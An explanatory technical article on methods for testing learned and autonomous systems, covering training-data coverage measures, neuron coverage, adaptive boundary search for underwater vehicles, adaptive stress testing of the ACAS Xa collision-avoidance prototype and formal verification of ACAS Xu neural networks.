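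A trained network has no "if" statements to limit how many conditions interact, and a few units can produce a six-factor interaction. Training may still favour simpler behaviour, in which case most of an agent's failures would involve few factors, as in conventional software. Testing this would require counting agents' failures by the number of factors involved, as NIST did for software. Until that is done for the kind of agent under test, a team that stops at three-factor combinations is assuming that the agent fails in the same way as conventional software.

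### Comparing training data with the conditions of use

With a learned system, testers can ask a different question. Instead of comparing the tests with every possible combination, they can compare the conditions of use with the conditions in training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this, set-difference coverage. If S is the training data and T is the data from operations, then

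set-difference coverage = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the t-way combinations that occur in operations but never in training, and the denominator counts all that occur in operations. Despite the measure's name, lower values are better. A value of 0 means that training included every combination that occurs in operations, and 1 means that it included none of them.

Suppose the simulator in the six-factor example never combined the highest turn rate with the highest sensor delay, although both occur together in service. One of the 135 pairs is missing, so the measure is 0.7 percent for pairs. The missing pair also removes 12 triples (2.2 percent) and 81 complete cells (11 percent). Because the same gap gives a higher percentage as t rises, a figure means little without its t.

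The measure records only whether a combination occurred. Over a long training run, a simulator that sampled the envelope evenly would occasionally produce even the failing cell. The gap would then be zero for every t, yet the agent would still fail there. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), examined how often combinations occur. With several classical learning algorithms on one open dataset, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more lopsided, and adding more data did not always help. Requiring a minimum count for each combination is sensible, but these results give no reason to expect one threshold to work everywhere.

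### The experiment on aircraft in satellite images

The best-known demonstration of set-difference coverage uses a network that detects aircraft in satellite images. *ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, uses a public set of 32,000 colour images, each 20 by 20 pixels, of which 8,000 show an aircraft. It splits them by location into 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the southern images reached 98 percent accuracy on held-out southern images but only 92.19 percent on the northern ones. A network trained on the northern images showed no such drop on the southern ones, even though the northern set is about half the size.

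The collection came with almost no description of the images beyond their location, so the team calculated 12 factors from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. The team divided each factor's range into three bands and counted pairs of one band and the correct answer, "aircraft" or "no aircraft". There are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
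|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other set | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The smaller set covers more combinations, which matches the direction of the drop in accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) lists the eight pairs that the southern images lack. All eight involve images that contain an aircraft and are either dark or strongly varied in colour or brightness. A tester can use such a list to decide which images to collect, such as pictures of aircraft in dark scenes. However, the comparison is weak evidence that the measure predicts accuracy, because it covers only two directions between two sets of images, and chance alone would get the order right half the time.

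Ahamed and colleagues then used the gaps to choose extra training data. They added every northern image that contained a missing combination to the southern training set and tested the new network on the remaining northern images. For comparison, they instead added the same number of northern images chosen at random. They trained three networks for each case and averaged their accuracy.

| Images added | Largest combinations considered | Chosen by coverage | Chosen at random |
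|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3-way, with the answer | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 3-way, all | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 4-way, with the answer | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 4-way, all | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 5-way, with the answer | 97.08% | 96.15% |

The 395 chosen images improved test results more than 879 random ones did, but the two columns come from different tests, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. Moving the images with missing combinations into the training set removed them from the test, while most of them stayed in the test for the randomly retrained networks. In the 395-image case, if the randomly retrained networks got a little under half of these images wrong, the easier test would account for the whole difference. Ahamed and colleagues propose keeping some of these images out of the training set and testing both networks on them.

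Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) came closer to that test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, which used handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Their four factors were the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and the image's region on a map where a second network had placed similar images close together. An image counted as uncovered if the upright images lacked at least one of its six pairs of factor values.

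| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Pairs absent from the upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The last two columns support the measure, because the network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. The third column is much less encouraging, because the share of absent pairs stays between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy falls from 95 to 17 percent. The correlation that Cody and colleagues report uses the reverse figure, the share of pairs in the upright images that are missing from the rotated ones, which rises from 4 to 28 percent. They found no correlation when they left out the map region, because rotation hardly changes whether a digit has a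 loop or how dark it is.

At 90 degrees, the network was wrong on 79 percent of the images whose pairs were all covered, because the four factors did not describe what had changed. Similarly, a test set for an intercept agent could cover every combination of altitude, speed and range but omit a new kind of radar noise that makes the agent fail.

Choosing the factors is therefore an experimental question. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) studied it with RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images, by systematically including and excluding particular conditions. They found that landscape type, hour of day and image resolution had statistically significant effects on precision, the share of reported aircraft that are real. They found no such effect for season or for how far the camera pointed away from straight down. A test team could run the same kind of trial on an agent in simulation,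 retraining it without one band of a factor to see whether that factor should be counted.

### What testers need to know about the training data

Set-difference coverage needs no access to the network's weights. Cody and colleagues count this as an advantage because governments often buy a model without full rights to it. But the measure needs a description of the training data, so a buyer without the data or a summary of them cannot calculate it.

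For a set of images, the description is a table with one row per image. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, it is a record of what happened in the simulator, and the developers have to decide early to keep one. The starting conditions of each attempt are easy to record, but the agent also learns from everything it meets during the attempt, so the record should include altitude, closure speed and other factors as they change. It should also show when in training each combination occurred, because a poor early version of the agent may have entered low, slow positions that later versions avoided. Those early visits provide little evidence of how well the final agent handles such positions.

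A developer unwilling to hand over raw data could supply counts instead. In the six-factor example, the developer would report how often training included each of the 540 triples. The two sides would have to agree on the factors and bands first, because nobody can split a finished count into finer bands.

The testers also need operating data to compare with the training data, but a new aircraft has none yet. Planners can assemble an expected set from mission plans and exercises, but the comparison will then show only how closely the training data match what planners expect. Factors that an enemy controls are the hardest to forecast.

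In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesise that testers need fewer samples for the same assurance if they have the model, fewer still if they also have the training data and algorithms, and even fewer with the engineering models of the whole system. A programme office could then weigh the price of data rights against the price of testing. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it does not give the size of the saving, which the office would need to decide whether the rights are worth buying. Set-difference coverage, however, cannot be calculated at all without training records.

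### Counting active neurons

Testers who have access to the network's internals can also measure coverage of its neurons. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The measure is modeled on line coverage, on the reasoning that a neuron that has never been active may hide a mistake, as an untested line of code may. DeepGauge (2018) refined it by dividing the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into many sections and counting how many sections the tests reached. It also counted outputs outside that range.

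Two small networks for the six-factor example show that the analogy with lines of code is weak. The first works like the network described earlier. Six neurons each detect one condition, a seventh becomes active only when all six are active, and the agent then fails. The second network has the same six neurons but no seventh. It adds their outputs, each 1 or 0, to score the wrong manoeuvre, and chooses that manoeuvre if its score exceeds the right one's fixed score of 5.5. The two networks behave identically in all 729 cells.

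The 12-test array activates each of the first six neurons at least once, so neuron coverage is six out of seven, or 86 percent, in the first network and 100 percent in the second. A tester who worked out how to activate the idle neuron in the first network would find the failure, but the second network has no idle neuron to investigate. Which network a developer gets depends on how training happens to arrange the weights, which the tester does not control.

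The plain version of the measure would probably also approach its maximum too quickly to be useful for a flying agent. An agent that makes ten decisions a second processes 600 observations in a one-minute intercept, and many neurons are active for a large share of inputs. After a few flights, most neurons that can be active will have been active at least once.

Experiments have given little support to the idea that higher neuron coverage finds more faults. In a 2019 paper on structural coverage, Li and colleagues tested unmanipulated inputs and found no correlation between the number of misclassified inputs in a test set and its coverage. They also argued that most of the internal patterns a coverage measure counts can arise only from adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network. If so, a tester trying to cover the last few percent of patterns would mostly collect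 inputs that never occur naturally. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less natural.

Cody and colleagues say that their digit experiment refutes the first of these findings. They argue that factors calculated from the data are equivalent to the network's input layer, so a correlation there counts against Li and colleagues. This argument is unconvincing because set-difference coverage compares two sets of data without using neuron outputs, and its correlation with accuracy depended on one carefully built factor. The digit experiment supports measuring coverage of inputs, but it does little to weaken the case against neuron coverage.

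All of these experiments used networks that classify inputs, mostly images, one at a time. An agent's mistakes can build up over many decisions that each look acceptable. Neither a count of neurons nor one of starting conditions measures the order of events. Testers can add sequences to the input count, such as "target turns left, then the data become stale", but the number of combinations grows quickly with sequence length.

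### How to read a coverage figure

The coverage percentage depends on which factors the team chooses and how it divides them into bands, not on the agent. If each factor has three equal bands, the 12-test array covers 100 percent of the pairs. With ten equal bands per factor, there are 1,500 pairs, and the same 12 tests cover at most 12 percent. A team that promises "full pairwise coverage" in its test plan should therefore list the factors and bands, and reviewers should ask who chose them and why.

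A gap, by contrast, is reliable information once the factors and bands are fixed. If no training attempt combined a hard turn with stale data, the team can fly that combination, ask for more training or keep the agent out of it. Any confidence about that combination has to come from somewhere other than data, but the gap does not prove that the agent will fail there. The network still classified 81 percent of the uncovered digits correctly when they were rotated by 15 degrees. Measuring coverage again after the flights is also worthwhile, because crews rarely hit the planned conditions exactly and may have left a gap that the plan did not have.

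Full coverage without a failure rules out only failures that occur every time a particular combination of up to t bands occurs, whatever the values within those bands. It cannot rule out a failure that needs more than t factors, occurs in only part of a band, depends on a factor nobody listed, or happens only some of the time. To exclude those, a team would need a proof that holds over all inputs, or enough tests to bound the probability of failure.

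Coverage also doesn't help a team decide which gap to close first. Every missing combination counts the same, whether it would lead to a slow intercept or a collision, and the results of earlier tests do not affect the count. If the agent barely completed the intercept in test 3 of the 12-test array, a crew following the plan would still fly test 4 next.

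## The Range Adversarial Planning Tool and adaptive choice of test points

In adaptive sampling, the results so far determine which test comes next. If the agent barely completed the intercept in test 3, the team would try more tests under similar conditions before moving on. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which uses this method for unmanned vehicles, and installed it at the Navy's undersea warfare centre at Keyport. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain that test ranges can run very few live tests of increasingly complex vehicles. The tool runs many simulated missions and recommends a few of them for the range.

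The Range Adversarial Planning Tool searches for performance boundaries, places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the outcome. The team learns little from a test that the vehicle is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a method meant to find the boundaries with as few simulations as possible. Earlier searches mostly looked for collisions. They needed a purpose-built measure of how close the vehicle had come to one, and they tended to stop at the first failure and refine it.

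### From a first batch to a live test

The fullest account of the method is Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis by the engineer who led work on the tool's algorithms. Test engineers first choose the factors, their ranges and the scores, such as whether the vehicle reached its goal and whether it came home safely. The process then runs as follows:

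1. Simulate a first batch of missions under randomly chosen conditions.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all the results so far.
3. Generate many random candidate points, rate each one with the model and simulate the batch with the highest ratings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of simulations runs out.
5. Group the results into kinds of behaviour. With pass-or-fail scores, each combination of scores is a group, such as "completed the mission but broke a safety rule". With continuous scores, a clustering algorithm groups similar values.
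6. Match each run with the nearest run in a different group, and keep the closest pairs. These pairs mark the boundaries.
7. Choose some of the pairs for live testing.

In one pair of simulated missions, an underwater vehicle tried to get past a barrier, gave up and went to an area where it had to transmit data. One mission had a shorter time window for transmitting, so the vehicle left the barrier earlier and saved enough fuel to complete its tasks. It then got stuck between the barrier and a forbidden area, ran low on fuel and cut through the forbidden area to get home. In the other mission, it broke no safety rule but failed to finish its tasks. Few engineers would have guessed that the length of a transmission window could affect whether the vehicle entered a forbidden area.

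A pair also gives a flight crew an expected result for each side of the boundary. Build-up requires these expected results, which are otherwise hard to provide for an agent. The crew can fly the side where the simulation predicts success and stop if the aircraft behaves differently.

### How the tool rates a candidate

One of the tool's surrogate models is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For every untested point x, it supplies a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The calculation is easiest to follow with a single test result y, measured as a difference from the average. Let s be the standard deviation of results before any testing, and let c be the correlation between the result at x and the result at the tested point. The correlation falls from 1 towards 0 as the two points move apart. Then

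μ(x) = c·y and σ(x) = s√(1 − c²)

If the miss distance at the tested point was 20 metres above average and c is 0.8, the model predicts 16 metres above average at x, with 60 percent of the original uncertainty. With many results, the model combines them all, weighting each by how close it is to x and to the other results.

Mullins rates each candidate with the formula

rating(x) = |∇μ(x)|ᵍ · σ(x)ᵛ

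where ∇μ(x) is the slope of the predicted result and the exponents g and v set the balance between the two terms. Suppose both exponents are 1. A candidate with a slope of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.1 rates 0.2, while one with a slope of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.6 rates 0.3, so the tool prefers the second. If the formula used only the uncertainty, the runs would end up spread evenly. If it used only the slope, they would pile up on the first boundary found.

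Gaussian processes become slow as results accumulate, because fitting ten times as many results takes about a thousand times as long. For large studies, Mullins replaced the slope with the disagreement among the tested points nearest the candidate, and the uncertainty with their average distance from it. For pass-or-fail scores, disagreement is the share of pairs of neighbours with different outcomes. With three passes and two failures, 6 of the 10 pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.6.

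### The vehicles tested and the size of the gain

Mullins first measured the gain on invented mathematical functions with known boundaries. The comparison method was a Sobol sequence, a space-filling design similar in purpose to a Latin hypercube. The table gives the number of runs each method needed to cover 90 percent of the boundaries.

| Test function | Sobol sequence | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
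|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, mixture of slopes and cliffs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Two factors, flat regions with sharp edges | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three factors, flat regions with sharp edges | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The adaptive methods did better in every comparison, by between an eighth and just over half. The exact margins are less reliable than the ranking, because the same set of results gives the nearest-neighbour method only 59 percent coverage of the second function after 1,000 runs. That is inconsistent with reaching 90 percent after 500, unless the two figures define coverage differently.

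The vehicle studies used simulated underwater craft. In the 2017 study, the vehicle had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out, and the six factors were the east and north positions of three obstacles. A larger study in the thesis had 18 factors, including the start time (which set the tide), the positions of obstacles and the transmission window. Mullins submitted about a million missions for each method and obtained 850,000 valid runs from the Sobol sequence and 883,000 from the adaptive search.

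The adaptive search produced more examples of rare outcomes. Runs on the most common boundary fell by 20 percent, while runs on each of the others rose by at least half. Runs were on average only about 10 percent closer to a boundary, a small gain in precision. Nobody knew where the true boundaries lay, so the study could not show how many of them either method had missed. Because the search favors rare outcomes, the share of failures in its sample is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

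None of these studies used an aircraft, and none of the vehicle software in them contained a neural network. The vehicle with six factors used Tangent Bug, a hand-written path-finding algorithm, and the one with 18 factors used hand-written behaviours, such as "avoid obstacles" and "return home", and rules for prioritising them. Mullins also used adaptive sampling to work out how a bomb-disposal robot with a five-jointed arm could right itself after tipping over, but that work concerned the robot's geometry. The only neural network in the thesis was a copy of an underwater vehicle's control software, which Mullins trained to speed up simulation.

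The Department of Defense nevertheless recommends boundary search for autonomous systems in general, including those with AI that testers do not fully understand. Its September 2025 guidebook lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool with two others. BEAST Mode (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques) does boundary search in JMP, a commercial statistics package. MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems) comes from NASA. The guidebook lists all three as tools for finding where a model's output changes quickly or departs from its usual pattern, but does not rank them. A team choosing among them could run each on a function with known boundaries, as Mullins did.

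### The six-factor example with and without warning

Whether an adaptive search finds the one cell where all six conditions hold depends on how the agent performs around it.

In the first version of the example, performance gets worse gradually as more of the six conditions hold. The miss distance is 10 metres where three or fewer hold, 20 where four hold, 30 where five hold and 40 in the failing cell. Anything above 35 metres is a failure. The miss distance is above 10 metres in 73 cells, a tenth of the envelope, so a first batch of 64 random runs would almost certainly include some of them.

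From there, even a crude search that changes one factor at a time to a different third finds the failure quickly. From a run with a miss distance of 20 metres, two of the 12 possible changes raise the miss distance to 30 metres. From that new point, one of the 12 possible changes leads to the failure. The team therefore needs at most 24 runs after the first batch. The tool would search less directly, because its formula favours steep slopes on every side of the raised area, not just the way up. But even if it only kept the next 100 runs inside the 73 cells, spread at random, the chance of hitting the failing cell would be 75 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 runs spread at random through the whole envelope.

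In the second version, the miss distance is 10 metres everywhere outside the failing cell, with no warning near the failure. The first 64 runs have a 92 percent chance of all giving the same result. If they do, the surrogate model is flat, every candidate has a slope and rating of zero, and the choice among them is arbitrary. The search then does no better than spreading the runs evenly until one happens to land in the failing cell. After that, it is useful for mapping the edges of the failure.

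Between these extremes, the result depends on how far the warning reaches.

| Where the miss distance is raised | Share of envelope | Chance that 64 random runs include a raised value |
|---|---|---|
| Where four or more conditions hold | 10% | 99.9% |
| Where five or more conditions hold | 1.8% | 68% |
| Only in the failing cell | 0.14% | 8% |

Recording only pass or fail turns the first version into the second, because all 72 cells with a warning count as passes. Mullins met a similar problem with an underwater vehicle that sometimes turned back early because it estimated that it had too little fuel to travel against the tide. The pass-or-fail mission score varied less at that point than elsewhere in the envelope, so it was a poor guide to the change in behaviour, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply there.

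### Which version a neural agent resembles

The search can handle sudden changes in performance. The vehicle's early return was one such change, produced by hand-written rules, and the sharp-edged test functions consist almost entirely of them. In those functions, however, each outcome covers a sizeable region, so a coarse first batch of test points lands on both sides of the edges. A small pocket of failure surrounded by flat performance is harder to find, and Mullins's test functions do little to test that case.

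A well-trained agent should arguably give some warning. If its scores for two manoeuvres are accurate, both work about equally well at the point where it switches between them, so the miss distance hardly changes there. It jumps only if the scores are wrong. This argument is weakest for the failures that testers most want to find, because wrong scores are a likely cause of them.

The direct evidence is thin. Mullins found that the performance boundaries of the neural copy correlated closely with those of the original software, and that distance from a boundary predicted well how accurately the copy behaved. This is mildly encouraging, because a boundary search concentrates its runs where the copy was least reliable. But the network learned by imitating a working controller, whereas an intercept agent learns by trial and error, and a comparison over ordinary scenarios could easily miss a pocket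 that fills 0.14 percent of the envelope. The experiment with rotated digits also seems to support gradual decline, since accuracy fell steadily as the angle grew. However, that accuracy was averaged over many images, and any single image may have gone from right to wrong at one particular angle.

A team can gather better evidence on whether adaptive search suits its own agent. It can start from each failure already found in simulation, change one factor at a time and record where the miss distance returns to normal. If the miss distance usually stays abnormal well beyond the failure, adaptive search is a good use of the remaining runs. Failures that were easy to find will be over-represented in this sample, so it is sensible to keep some runs for evenly spread points whatever the result.

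### Too many factors, random results and an imperfect simulator

Adding a third factor to the sharp-edged function increased the number of runs the nearest-neighbour method needed from 500 to 12,100. Full coverage is infeasible with 18 factors. The 883,000 valid runs provide about three for each combination of the factors' low and high settings.

Mullins's remedy estimates how strongly each factor affects the outcome and shrinks the range of the weak ones when measuring the distance between points. In a test with up to ten irrelevant factors added to the three-factor function, the ordinary nearest-neighbour search lost about 90 percent of its precision, meaning the share of runs close to a boundary. The version with the remedy lost about 15 percent. The remedy helps when only a few factors matter, but in the six-factor example all six do. It also cannot estimate the factors' importance if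 every run so far has given the same result.

Random results also weaken the search. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, blurred the edges of a test function so that either outcome could occur near a boundary. The adaptive search kept its advantage while the blur was narrow. Once the blurred zones overlapped across the whole space, it spread its runs as evenly as a Sobol sequence. Errors scattered at random throughout the space do more harm, because each one looks like a boundary. In the thesis, performance dropped steeply as the rate of such errors rose from 0 to 10 percent, but it stayed better than that of the Sobol sequence. Testers of a neural agent can avoid some of this randomness by turning off the agent's random choice of actions during the search.

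The Department of Defense notes that the method requires sufficiently representative simulations. Boundary scenarios are especially sensitive to simulator errors, since a small shift in the boundary can put both members of a close pair on the same side. Mullins argues for pairs that straddle a boundary without lying too close to it. Before the live tests at Keyport, the laboratory's team measured the real vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use in the Chesapeake Bay, added tide data from stations near the range and gave the simulated navigation system realistic drift. The team then ran five boundary pairs in the water and compared the vehicle's paths with the simulated ones. Mullins describes the field tests as validated on the vehicle, but five pairs are a small sample of boundaries that extend through many dimensions.

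When an agent is trained in simulation, searching for failures in the same simulator cannot reveal those caused by the simulator's errors, a difficulty that these vehicles did not have. An agent that learned to exploit an error in the drag model could pass every simulated test and still fail in the air. A separately built second simulator would expose some of these failures, as would test flights at points where the two simulators disagree.

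The tool also fixes each scenario before the run begins. In an intercept, the target can turn at any moment, and whether the agent fails may depend on when it turns and what happened before. Finding such failures requires searching over whole sequences of events.

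## Failure search and proof on the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

A collision-avoidance system has to cope with whatever two pilots do in the minute before their aircraft meet, so its testers have to search through sequences of pilot actions. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) tracks nearby traffic and advises the pilot how to manoeuvre when another aircraft becomes a threat. It is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners carry now. Its designers used a computer to calculate a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the best score.

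This section covers two of the several versions of ACAS X. ACAS Xa, for airliners, advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, and the part discussed here advises left or right turns. Engineers used adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures in simulation, on a prototype of ACAS Xa, which was not a neural network. Other researchers used formal verification, mathematical proof about what a program can do, on experimental neural networks that approximate the ACAS Xu lookup table. Because these are different systems, success with one is no evidence about the other.

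The networks exist because the ACAS Xu table is too big for certified aircraft computers. It covers 120 million situations, each described by seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder). For each situation it holds a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Even after designers shrank it by a factor of 180, the table took up more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) first trained one large network to reproduce the scores. It needed 2.4 MB and chose the same advice as the table in 98 percent of situations, but it took 50 times as long to run.

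They then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 adjustable numbers. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. The difference of about 21 events is too small to show that the networks are safer, but the result is good evidence that they are not much worse on average.

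### A test made of many small disturbances

In the six-factor intercept test, the team fixes all the conditions at the start. If the target can also turn left, turn right or fly straight in each second of a 50-second intercept, every starting point has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible continuations. A test design that lists its points in advance can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treated the search as a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. The system under test stays fixed while a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as what the pilots do next. Each simulated encounter earns a total reward:

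total = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the encounter ends in a failure, or − d if it does not

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the situation at that step, and p is the probability of the disturbance according to a model of normal behaviour. R is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the encounter came to a failure. If the bonus is large enough, any encounter that ends in failure scores higher than any that doesn't.

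The sum of the logarithms then determines how the failures rank. Suppose one failure requires two disturbances with a probability of 1/10 each, and another requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1/1,000. The first loses 4.6 points and the second loses 6.9, so the first ranks higher. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest reward is also the most likely. This ranking is useful because an intruder that behaves wildly enough can nearly always cause some failure, and designers learn little from such failures.

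The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a branching record of the disturbances it has tried:

1. Reset the simulator to the same starting situation.
2. Follow the recorded branches. At each one, either try a new random disturbance or repeat the old one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward after that disturbance, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the disturbance, and c sets how much to explore.
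3. On reaching a situation that is not in the record, add it and choose disturbances at random until the encounter ends.
4. Add up the reward and update Q for every recorded disturbance along the way.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of encounters and return the sequence with the highest reward.

The algorithm needs no information about the state of the encounter. It sets the seed numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator, and the same seeds always replay the same encounter. Lee and colleagues could therefore test ACAS Xa as a sealed software file from the Federal Aviation Administration. A government team could test a contractor's agent in the same way, without access to its weights.

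### Near mid-air collisions in the ACAS Xa prototype

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data and ran 2,000 simulations of each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Ordinary random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

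The search started from positions likely to lead to a conflict and steered towards failure, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. Large random simulations of a later prototype gave rates between 1.7 and 187 per 10,000 encounters, depending on the set of encounters.

In one of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then followed an instruction to climb while below the other aircraft, and the two came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. Most failures, like this one, had several causes, and many required manoeuvres that pilots seldom make. The three-aircraft searches exposed a more serious flaw. The systems on board coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The systems then told all three to hold the same vertical speed, so none gained separation. The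 developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search found it independently.

The search could not find failures caused by bad sensor data or pilot disobedience, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Failures may also exist even when a search finds none.

The search can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded sequences in which only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS Xa failed, from 10 starting situations. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 sequences in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting situations. Some of the ACAS Xa failures came from its later alerts, which are also why it disturbs pilots less often. A team with a retrained agent could use this method to look for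 situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

Like the surrogate-based search for performance boundaries, this method works best when performance worsens gradually near a failure. In the version of the six-factor example without any warning, every successful intercept has the same miss distance. The reward then differs between successes only through the likelihood of the disturbances, so it steers the search towards ordinary behaviour, and the search finds the failing cell only by chance.

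### From a claim about a region to a set of equations

Formal verification can rule out a failure that no search has found. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method called *Reluplex* and tried it on 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 units in six layers. To check a claim such as "the network never advises clear of conflict when an intruder is close ahead", the method works as follows:

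1. Write the region of inputs as upper and lower limits on distance, angles and speeds.
2. Write the network as equations. Each unit's input x is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and its output is y = max(0, x).
3. Add the opposite of the claim, here that "clear of conflict" has the best score.
4. Look for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions at once.

Any such numbers are a counterexample, a specific situation where the claim fails. If none exist, the claim holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody could test.

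Proof can be quicker than testing, as one of the small networks built earlier for the six-factor example shows. Its seventh unit outputs max(0, u₁ + … + u₆ − 5), where each u is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The agent fails when this output is above zero. When the starting range is in its highest third, the first condition does not hold, so u₁ is 0. The other five are at most 1, so the sum is at most 5 and the seventh unit outputs 0. This one calculation covers 243 of the 729 cells and every point inside them. Nine such calculations cover everything except the failing cell. The same reasoning works for the second network, which had no idle neuron that a coverage measure could reveal.

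The calculation is harder for a trained network because the limits on each unit are looser, and many units could be either on or off. Once the state of every unit is known, the equations are linear and can be solved with the simplex method, a standard procedure. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

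Reluplex avoids checking most of the combinations of "on" and "off" units. It lets a unit temporarily break the rule y = max(0, x), then repairs the violation, and splits the unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs. It also tightens the limits on all the units' values as it runs, which often shows that a unit can be in only one state. After Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the units, the tighter limits often determined the states of all the others.

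### The ten claims about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten claims. The third column below gives the share of a network's input space that each claim covers, taking the limits in claim 7 as the full range of each input. Each time is the total over all the networks for which the method gave an answer.

| | Claim | Share of inputs | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 0.02% | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
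| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 0.02% | False on 35 networks, proved on 1 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Under 0.00001% | Proved on 42 networks | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Under 0.00001% | Proved on 42 networks | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Under 0.00001% | Proved on 1 network | 5 |
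| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 0.05% | Proved on 1 network | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 100% | No answer on 1 network | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0.1% | False on 1 network | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Under 0.00001% | Proved on 1 network | 28 |
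| 10 | Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 0.003% | Proved on 1 network | 6 |

The counterexample to claim 8 was a real fault, in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had shown the same kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. Claim 2 failed on almost every network because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement needed correcting rather than the networks.

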